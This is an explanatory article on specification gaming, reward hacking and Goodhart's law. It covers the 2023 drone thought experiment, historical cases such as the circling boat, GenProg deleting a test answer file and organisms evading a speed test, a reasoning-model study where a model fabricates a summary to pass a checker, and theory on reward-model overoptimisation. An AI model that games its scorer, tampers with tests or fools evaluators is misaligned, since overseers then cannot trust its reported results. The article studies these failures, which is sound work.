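# Specification gaming and misspecified objectives: bad programming or AI behaviour?

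## What is a misspecified objective, and what is specification gaming?

A misspecified objective is a goal that an automated system can meet, or score highly on, without producing what its designers wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that exploits this gap by satisfying the objective as written but not its purpose. Because misspecification is a flaw in the objective and gaming is something the system does, the same failure can look like a human mistake or like machine behaviour, depending on which one the speaker focuses on.

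A story about a military drone put both descriptions into the news in 2023. Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London that May about a drone that "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator was making it lose points. Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). In *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim false after tracing it from the conference to an Instagram video of 2 June, the day the society published Hamilton's correction. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has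 denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023), and its origin is still unclear.

The details still matter because people constructed the story to make a point about objectives. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reprinted the society's summary of the talk. In the summary, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on whether to strike. The drone had been trained with points for destroying sites. When the operator refused a strike, the drone could not earn those points, so it attacked the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

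Hamilton gave no figures, but invented ones show the arithmetic. Suppose that each destroyed site earns 10 points, that the drone finds ten sites, and that the operator forbids three of the strikes. A drone that obeys ends with 70 points. One that kills the operator first and then hits all ten sites ends with 100. A penalty of 50 points for killing the operator brings that course down to 50, below obedience, but destroying the tower carries no penalty and still yields 100. None of this requires the drone to resent anybody or to know what a death is. It requires a rule that prefers higher totals, and a set of possible actions that includes the tower. (It also requires that silence from the operator count as permission to fire. If every strike needed a positive order, a drone without an operator would score nothing.)

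Commentators read the story in two ways. A post on the blog Jabberwocking blamed "a single misplaced priority" somewhere in the code, where someone had ranked killing missile sites above not killing operators. On that reading, the points were badly assigned. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reported that the drone apparently "didn't want to play by the rules", which implies that the drone itself chose to do something nobody had told it to do. The two readings are easy to mix, as in the blog's sentence about a misplaced priority, which ends with an AI "running wild".

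Paul Scharre, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, took a position between them in an interview for DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). He said such systems often surprise people by taking directions literally or finding "hacks in their reward system", but rarely by having some higher-level understanding and turning on their controllers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, doubted that the events could have happened as Hamilton described them. The events did not happen, so the story is not evidence about drones.

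### Objectives, rewards and scorers

An objective is what people build, train or tell a system to achieve, as they wrote it down or as a program measures it. The intended outcome is what they wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The drone's objective was to earn points for destroying missile sites. The intended outcome was presumably to destroy the sites that a commander wanted destroyed, without harming anyone on the drone's own side. The points were a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for an intended outcome that is harder to measure. The scorer is whatever decides whether a task counts as done, which can be a program, another AI model or a person.

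Hamilton's drone had supposedly learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The system being trained, called the agent, takes an action, and a piece of code called the reward function returns a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times. The designers write the reward function and the learning rule but don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, which is why both readings of the drone story have some basis.

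Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward function measured the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the block raises its bottom face one block's height above the table, but so does turning it upside down, which is much easier. The agent turned it over. Once someone has seen this behaviour, it is obvious that the objective should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

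Many current systems receive their objectives in ordinary language. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent in the wider sense when people connect it to tools, such as a command line or an email account, and let it take a series of actions without approving each one. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built a data-entry test for such agents. The model must complete a set of tasks, each described in its own file, and save all the answers. One file is empty; in the standard version, it should have contained an article to summarise. According to its instructions, the scorer is code that loosely checks whether every task has an answer in the right basic format. The model can report the missing article, or it can make up a summary and pass.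 The researchers count the made-up summary as gaming if it passes the check and does not mention that the article is missing.

No training takes place during that test, so whether gaming it counts as "reward hacking" depends on how the term is defined. Reward hacking is the usual name for specification gaming by a system trained or scored with a reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that some researchers use the term only for exploits during reinforcement learning, while others apply it to any exploitation of a scorer, including after training has ended.

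### Carrying out a bad objective, and finding a loophole in one

A household thermostat can have a misspecified objective without gaming anything. Suppose the owner wants a comfortable house and sets the thermostat to keep the hall at 20 degrees. If somebody props the front door open, the hall stays cold and the boiler runs all evening until the bedrooms are unbearably hot. Running the boiler is the thermostat's only response to a cold hall. Anyone can find the fault by checking what the setting leaves out.

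Specification gaming also happens in everyday life. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who gets credit for correct homework by copying another student's answers. The student earns the credit in a way the teacher didn't intend and learns nothing.

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Most later work starts from this definition, but read strictly, it covers both the thermostat and the student. The student's case differs because it involves search. There were several ways to get a high score, and the search picked out one that the designer had not meant to allow. The search can be a person's cunning, a training algorithm's trial and error, or a language model's reasoning about its task. The rest of Krakovna and colleagues' discussion, which describes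 shortcuts and loopholes, is mostly about cases that involve search, and it is useful to keep the word "gaming" for those.

A misspecified objective can go unnoticed and cause no harm until the system searching for solutions is capable enough to find the loophole. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a task is slightly misspecified, a very good training algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. The objective and the designer's mistake are the same in both cases, and only the system's ability differs. They still attribute gaming to misspecification of the task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, which on their account is working correctly.

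Nothing in the search itself marks such an action as gaming either. To call it gaming, one has to know what somebody intended. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, it also found a high-scoring action that experts had not foreseen, and people admired it. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the overturned block on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

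Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include that dependence in their definition. An action games the specification if it is "unintended by a model's developers or users" and scores highly on an evaluation function. Because this definition applies to the action rather than the outcome, it classifies some cases differently. In another of their settings, a model works as a customer service agent and is instructed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones may have helped all of them equally well, but the company's ratings no longer measure what the company thinks they measure. This is gaming under the 2026 definition without further argument, whereas under the 2020 wording one must first decide that honest ratings were part of the intended outcome.

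### From King Midas to Norbert Wiener

The idea is far older than computers. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink turn to gold too. Krakovna and colleagues cite the myth as a familiar example of specification gaming, but under the narrower usage it is only misspecification, because the magic fulfils the wish as worded without circumventing it.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, turned such tales into an engineering warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) observed that stories about magic usually assume it grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation from a company after its factory machinery kills his son. Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt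 from making unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His military example resembles Hamilton's drone. Wiener reasoned that a machine learning to wage nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since real nuclear wars could not supply the experience. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may achieve "a nominal victory on points" while the country is destroyed.

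From this he concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People still quote this line, but often leave out its condition. The warning applies to machines that act so fast, and with effects so hard to reverse, that nobody can step in before the action is complete. The owner of a slow machine can notice the bottles piling up and change the instruction, but a fast machine needs the right instruction from the start.

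Wiener opened the article by rejecting the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that, unlike his factory and war machine, was real. It learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that might be quite unforeseen. On his account, people supply the purpose, but the means of reaching it may come from the machine. Someone who holds that view can accept both readings of the drone story.

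### Four places where a fault can lie

Calling a system "badly programmed" doesn't explain whether the fault was in the objective, the code, the training or the permissions. In the drone story, it could be in any of them.

| Where the fault lies | What is wrong | What it could be in the drone story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The stated goal omits or misstates part of the intended outcome | The drone earns points for each destroyed site and none for heeding a refusal |
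| Code | A program does something other than what its specification says | A sign error adds the penalty for killing the operator instead of subtracting it |
| Training | The goal is sound, but the system learns something else | Operators in the practice runs never refuse a strike, so the drone never learns to stop for a refusal |
| Permissions | The system has means or authority that its task does not need | The drone's weapons will fire at positions on its own side |

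Real cases do not always fit into one row. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. This looks like a coding fault, but they attribute it to a failure of abstraction, because the task specification relied on the designer's assumption that the simulator's physics would match the real world's. Training faults also vary. In goal misgeneralisation, a system trained on a correct objective learns a different aim that happened to agree with it during training. Another fault occurs when designers train a second model on human judgements to supply the reward, and that model judges unfamiliar situations badly.

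Permissions are the easiest of the four to overlook, because the argument over Hamilton's story was mostly about the points. The War Zone asked why the drone would only lose points for attacking friendly forces, when its designers could have made such attacks impossible, for instance by geofencing, which confines a system's actions to set areas. A penalty only lowers the drone's score, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. In the invented figures above, a 50-point penalty protected the operator when the operator forbade three strikes out of ten. If the operator forbids eight, the penalty is too small, because the drone earns only 20 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator, even after the penalty. A block on firing at friendly positions holds whatever the score, though the designers still have to remember the tower when they set the boundary.

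## What does the classic catalogue of cases show?

Most of the well-known examples of specification gaming come from a few collections that researchers published between 2018 and 2020. Before then, researchers mostly shared the stories by word of mouth, at conferences and within research groups. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues sought first-hand written accounts through their field's mailing lists. They chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and made the contributors co-authors. In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or designs with random changes, a fitness function scores each copy, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation. The fitness function plays the same role as the reward function in reinforcement learning.

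Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted a broader list called *Specification gaming examples in AI* in April 2018. She merged several older lists, covered reinforcement learning as well as digital evolution, and invited readers to submit more cases through a form. The list began with 30 examples and had grown to around 60 by April 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues drew on it for their DeepMind article. An undated copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 74 lines, not all of which are cases. It is unclear how many cases the list holds today or which was added last.

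These cases are history by now. The ones below date from roughly 1994 to 2018, and none of the systems was a language model.

### Objectives that left something out

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, is the first-hand account of the most famous case. OpenAI had included CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning on racing games. Most players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would reflect a good race.

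The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Nothing had malfunctioned, since the game counted the points correctly and the learning algorithm increased them. The same score worked as an objective for human players because they already knew what a race was. As OpenAI pointed out, nearly all of them would try to finish the course, so an agent that learned by imitating them would have raced too.

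In an older case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network to drive the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and the fitness function measured their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The winning creatures were tall and rigid, and moved by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement began, so that falling no longer raised its score.

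Lehman and colleagues next describe a later experiment by Peter Krcah, who bred creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some grew into static towers. To close this loophole, he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. The new figures suggested a nearly tenfold improvement in jumping, but when he watched the creatures, he saw that the better objective had a loophole too. Each creature had a heavy head on a long pole, and it scored well by toppling forward, which swung its foot into the air.

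In both experiments the measure described the movement poorly. In other cases the measure is sound but lacks a condition that everybody took for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues used digital evolution to design a system of lenses. The result met every formal requirement and beat two earlier families of designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had written down that a lens should be a size somebody can make, because any optical engineer would already know that.

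Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a test around this kind of omission. An agent moves around a small grid and earns 50 points for reaching a goal, less one point per step. To get past a box in its way, the agent can push it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a longer route that leaves the box movable. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts a further 10 points if the box ends up in the corner. If the longer route takes two extra steps, an agent that jams the box gains two points on the visible score and loses eight on the hidden one. In tasks of this type, the two learning algorithms tested did well on the visible rewards and badly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm had any means of dealing with the problem, and they conceded that one could call the tests unfair to the agent. The gridworlds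 therefore demonstrate a mechanism by design, whereas the lens case was an accident.

### Flaws in the simulated world

Sims also tried to evolve fast swimmers. His physics simulator approximated motion in small steps, which was accurate enough at ordinary speeds but accumulated errors at high ones. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. The objective was reasonable, but the simulated physics was flawed.

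In 1997 Robert Feldt used digital evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt wanted a quick but gentle stop, so the score penalised stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced near-perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. These solutions applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress and gave a perfect score to a landing that would have destroyed the aircraft.

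An agent can achieve a record score by exploiting a bug of this kind. A team at the University of Freiburg trained an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert, with the game's score as the objective. After the agent completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the agent kept gaining points, which raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Krakovna and colleagues accept that such a result is a success for anyone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score, but it is a problem for someone who wants the task done.

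Researchers quarrelled over such failures long before the present debate about AI. William Punch worked with physicists to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which is physically impossible but which the model assigned a very low energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's side asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

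Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical reconfigurable chip, rather than in a simulator, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on quirks of that individual chip. When Thompson switched off elements that had no connection to the main circuit, its performance got worse, apparently because they had affected it electromagnetically. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution that exceeded expectations, and for Thompson's purposes it was. A manufacturer who needed ten thousand such circuits would call it a failure, because the fitness function never required the design to work on a second chip.

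### Scorers that accepted the wrong result

GenProg is a program that repairs other programs. A user supplies faulty software and a set of tests, and GenProg makes random edits, runs the tests on each edited version and breeds from the versions that pass the most. The objective is to pass the tests, and the intended outcome is software that works. Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described its failures in a keynote talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In one set of experiments, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers named "trusted-output.txt". GenProg produced a version that deleted the file, printed nothing and passed the tests. Lehman and colleagues add a detail missing from Weimer's slides: after one program deleted the answers, many other broken programs also received perfect scores.

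Other repairs in the talk passed their tests without deleting evidence. A sorting program's output had to be in sorted order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users. None of the server's five tests used that function, so GenProg removed it. After the team wrote a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair. Tests for runaway programs measured how much processor time a program used, so GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

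The deleted answer file differs from the empty list because the system changed the materials used to score it. Krakovna and colleagues call changing the stored form of an objective "reward tampering", and illustrate it with a hypothetical advanced AI that hijacks the computer it runs on. GenProg had already done a crude version of such tampering through random edits. It needed permission to delete the file, so a read-only copy of the answers would have stopped it whatever the tests rewarded.

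Weimer described these failures in different ways. On one slide he compared automated repair to a whiny child who was told to get into the bathtub but not to wash. On another he used the old programmers' phrase "Garbage In, Garbage Out", which blames whoever supplied the tests. A third slide concerned two pieces of testing software that encoded results differently, so that a program that always crashed registered as a pass. He asked his audience to imagine this at a company and say whose "fault" or "responsibility" it would be, but gave no answer on the slide.

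Even removing a function isn't always a failure. That depends partly on whether anyone needs the function, which a program's tests cannot show. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe a GenProg repair to a web server that closed a security hole but disabled one kind of text replacement. They replayed past traffic, and the share of requests whose results changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that losing a little-used function may be acceptable when the hole is severe and no human operator is available.

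A human scorer can also approve the wrong result. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated hand to grasp an object. They trained a reward model on the judgements of people who watched the hand through a camera, instead of writing a formula for grasping. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it looked like it was grasping the object. Krakovna and colleagues write that it learned to "fool the human evaluator". The training required no plan to deceive anyone, because it strengthened whatever movements earned approval.

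Charles Ofria's experiment makes a system seem even more cunning, and it shows in detail how little the system needs to give that impression. Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to study how they cope with high mutation rates without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. So he had the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady at first and then began to climb. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them.

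Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying speeds still rose. Organisms could copy faster by carrying out certain tasks, and some now did so only part of the time, at random. One that did a task half the time had an even chance of getting through the test without revealing its speed. Ofria eventually succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment. None of the organisms could represent a test or an experimenter. Random mutation produced many different behaviours, and the test removed only the fast copiers it detected.

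### How many of these were coding slips?

The famous case of the flipped Lego block is hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flip to a reward that left out some of the conditions for a stack. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) describe the original experiment in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They gave the agent partial rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, and a full reward of 1 for stacking it. They counted a brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that this was possible only if the arm was holding it. They report that the agent flipped the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick".

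That sounds like a slip, since the designers had a sensible test but measured from the wrong spot. In the later retelling, the fault is in the objective, which describes stacking incompletely. Popov and colleagues also list a failure that involved no slip. Each partial reward was correct, but an agent holding the brick would not stack it, because it would stop receiving the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

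| Where the fault lay | Case | Was there a coding slip? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete reward | Boat circling for points | No. The game counted its points correctly |
| Incomplete reward | Falling and toppling creatures | No. The programs measured what their designers had chosen |
| Incomplete reward | Flipped block | Probably, going by Popov and colleagues; no, going by Krakovna and colleagues |
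| Bug in the simulator | Aircraft stopped by zero force | Yes. A number overflowed |
| Bug in the simulator | Twitching swimmers | Partly. A known approximation failed at high speed |
| Scorer that could be fooled | Deleted answer file | Yes. The test gave a pass when the file was missing |
| Scorer that could be fooled | Hovering hand | No. The evaluators saw only one angle |
| Scorer that could be fooled | Organisms that stopped copying | No. The experimenter had kept the test inputs constant |
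| Omitted side condition | Lens 20 metres thick | No. The design met the formal requirements |
| Omitted side condition | Circuit tied to one chip | No. The task never mentioned other chips |

Only the aircraft and answer file cases are clearly coding errors, though the block and swimmer cases are debatable. In the other six, a programmer could have checked every line against the specification and found nothing to correct. In most of those six, someone had still misjudged what a score measured or what a test would catch, and they usually realised this only after seeing the result.

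### How much weight the cases can bear

Lehman and colleagues describe their selection as a "greatest hits" collection. They conclude from its diversity and abundance that surprises are common in digital evolution, but 32 selected cases can't show that, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. They suggest that a survey of researchers could measure how often surprises happen. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, has the same limitation by design. It includes only behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and its 60 examples come from an unknown total.

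The true rate could also be higher than it appears from the collections. Researchers who find a loophole usually close it, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues say this is why such failures rarely appear in the scientific literature. Their own selection favours entertaining failures, and we can't tell from either collection whether that bias is larger than the effect of dull failures going unpublished.

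Retellings also tend to leave out what happened next. Popov and colleagues revised their training and produced a controller that stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starting positions. Sims evolved creatures that could walk and swim. GenProg made better repairs when people wrote better tests. These researchers could inspect a result and start again, like Wiener's factory owner with a slow machine, and nobody was hurt. The cases are good evidence that a sensible-looking objective can fail on the first attempt, but not that it will keep failing after people have inspected the results. Krcah and Ofria did each need more than one correction.

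Measuring the rate of specification gaming requires a fixed set of tasks and a check that the system was not trying to pass. Le Goues and colleagues recount that program repair research moved in this direction after GenProg, as researchers ran repaired programs on tests the repair tool had never used and compared the repairs with those of human developers. These researchers called the failures "overfitting". Researchers now run similar counts on language models.

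Some cases have changed in retelling. The objects that the boat hits are "targets" in OpenAI's account, green blocks in the DeepMind article and "powerups" in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022). That difference is trivial, but the DeepMind article also treats the points as a shaping reward, an extra that designers add to guide learning, although OpenAI had used the game's own score. OpenAI had not deployed the boat agent and attributed its behaviour to a misspecified reward, yet the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures, classifies the case as "post-deployment" and gives "AI" as the main cause. Other entries had weak sources from the start. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the source for a robot arm that moved a table instead of the block on it is an issue that somebody filed on GitHub, a software site. The cases from Lehman and colleagues' collection,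 from OpenAI and from Weimer are more reliable because the people who ran the experiments described them.

People game objectives too, as the student with the copied homework showed, and so do animals. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handler rewarded it with fish for bringing litter. The dolphin hid litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, each of which earned it another fish.

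A more serious objection is that simulator bugs may not matter outside simulators, since the real world has no rounding errors to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Extending their reading of the sliding robot, they reply that the bug represents any false assumption about the world in which a system will act. For example, the designers of a system for optimising road traffic might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find one. They add that most such assumptions are details that never occurred to the designer, and that designers will miss more of them as tasks become too complicated for anyone to consider everything.

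The traffic system is hypothetical, but two of the older cases support the reply. Thompson's circuit exploited a real chip, and the test that GenProg defeated was real software. The reply is weaker on how an agent would find such a flaw. The search that produced Sims's swimmers could fail any number of times, because simulated physics runs faster than real physics and the failures did no harm. A traffic system that learned by trial and error on real roads would cause visible trouble long before it found a security hole. An agent that can read source code may need far fewer attempts, so the newer cases with language models are more relevant to this point than anything in the catalogue.

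## Why does pursuing a proxy lead to bad outcomes?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once somebody relies on it to control events. People usually quote a shorter version of Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

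Both versions fit the circling boat and the toppling creatures, but neither explains why the collapse happens or how bad it gets. The cause and severity depend on how the proxy differs from the intended outcome. Some differences leave people with less than they expected from the proxy, while others leave them worse off than if they had not pursued it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation, the search for ever higher scores, can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

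In the simplest variant, called regressional, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. In the extremal variant, the search reaches conditions where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who learned how readings relate to damage in ordinary weather would then underestimate the damage in a gale.

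The causal variant occurs when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. Wind speed at a site is a good guide to how much power a windmill there will produce, but building many windmills in one area can slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when someone understands the original relationship perfectly. The adversarial variant requires a second party with different goals. In French-colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

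These variants often occur together. The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to the grouping because "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and regressional error doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was about. The second objection has some merit, because regressional error on its own makes people too optimistic without making the outcome worse. The calculation below shows why.

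### Picking the best of many options

Suppose a company tests every job applicant and hires whoever scores highest. Each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error. Ability and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected result for three sizes of applicant pool.

| Applicants | Score of the person hired | Ability of the person hired | Ability of the best applicant |
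| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Half of the winning score comes from ability and half from error, because the two vary equally. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal distributions, in which the true value's share of the score is its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the error's. If the test were less reliable and its error had a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for ability, ability's share would fall to one tenth. The winner among 1,000 applicants would then score about 10 and have an ability of about 1.

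A larger pool produces a better hire even with the bad test. The company only has to discount the scores, so *Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat.

But a larger pool can make the hire worse if the error is occasionally enormous. This happens if ability is distributed as before but the chance that the error exceeds any number x (from 1 upwards) is 1/x², as it might be if a few applicants had got hold of some of the answers. The expected ability of the person hired is then only about 0.3 with 100 applicants, 0.08 with 1,000 and 0.03 with 10,000, even though the winning scores are higher than before.

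Suppose an applicant scores 10. If errors follow the bell curve, an error of 10 is so rare that the score more plausibly combines an ability of 5 with an error of 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as an ability of 0 with an error of 10. If errors follow the 1/x² rule, large errors are uncommon but not extremely rare, while an ability of 5 still is. An average ability of 0 with an error of 10 is then more than 30,000 times as likely as an ability of 5 with an error of 5. Under this rule, the higher the score, the more likely it is to come from error alone.

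Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense and independent of the true value, and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then selecting for higher and higher scores eventually gives an expected true value no better than the average of all the options. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since it leaves people where they would have been without any selection.

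Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developers usually also subtract a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope that the reward model will be accurate for answers from a model that stays close to the original.

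A heavy-tailed error can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose a model behaves as before, except that once in a million replies it produces an answer that the reward model mistakenly scores at ten million. Its average score rises by ten. Its average usefulness hardly changes, and neither does its KL divergence from the original model, provided the original was not too unlikely to produce such answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a heavy-tailed reward, there is always some policy (a rule for choosing actions) with as high an average score and as small a divergence as one likes. Training may not find such a policy, and they think it more likely that both the score and the divergence would grow.

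Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The rewards looked light-tailed when they sampled text, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A language model that used the best string they found in one reply out of a hundred would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, while moving far from the original model. This is somewhat reassuring about those two models, but the guarantee for light tails also requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they say that real reward models seem to violate this.

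In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call useless optimisation the weak Goodhart's law and harmful optimisation the strong Goodhart's law. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. The company with the leaked answers has a weak Goodhart problem, since its hires are no worse than random ones. A strong Goodhart problem can arise when the measure leaves out something important.

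### Leaving something out

Suppose a hospital has ten units of money to divide between operations (a) and cleaning (b). Its true utility is ln a + ln b, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each additional unit spent on either is worth less than the one before. The hospital's target, however, counts only operations.

With one unit for operations and nine for cleaning, utility is 2.2. Moving money to operations helps at first, and utility reaches its maximum of 3.2 at five units each. Someone watching both numbers up to that point would conclude that the target works. But the target still rewards further cuts to cleaning. At nine and one, utility is back to 2.2. At 9.9 and 0.1 it is about zero, and it falls without limit as the cleaning budget approaches zero. This happens without any error in counting operations or any rare event.

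Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and a robot pursues a proxy that covers only some of them. The theorem has these assumptions:

- People's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses more of them.
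- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any chosen level of utility. (Formally, the set of feasible states at or above each utility level is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The proxy is continuous and increases with each attribute it includes, and the robot optimises it as far as possible.

Then, for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually brings people to that level or below it, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers included and whichever algorithm the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a guarantee this broad requires the compactness condition. The typical way to satisfy it is with diminishing returns, as in the hospital, and some technical conditions.

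The harm the theorem predicts is easiest to avoid when attributes have high floors. If a regulator required the hospital to spend at least one unit on cleaning, utility could not fall below 2.2, however hard the managers pursued the target. Laws, habits or physical limits often set such floors for real attributes, and where the floors are high, the theorem gives no reason to expect unlimited harm. It does explain why a small omission from the objective can do a lot of harm. The robot takes resources from whatever the objective leaves out, because doing so does not lower its score.

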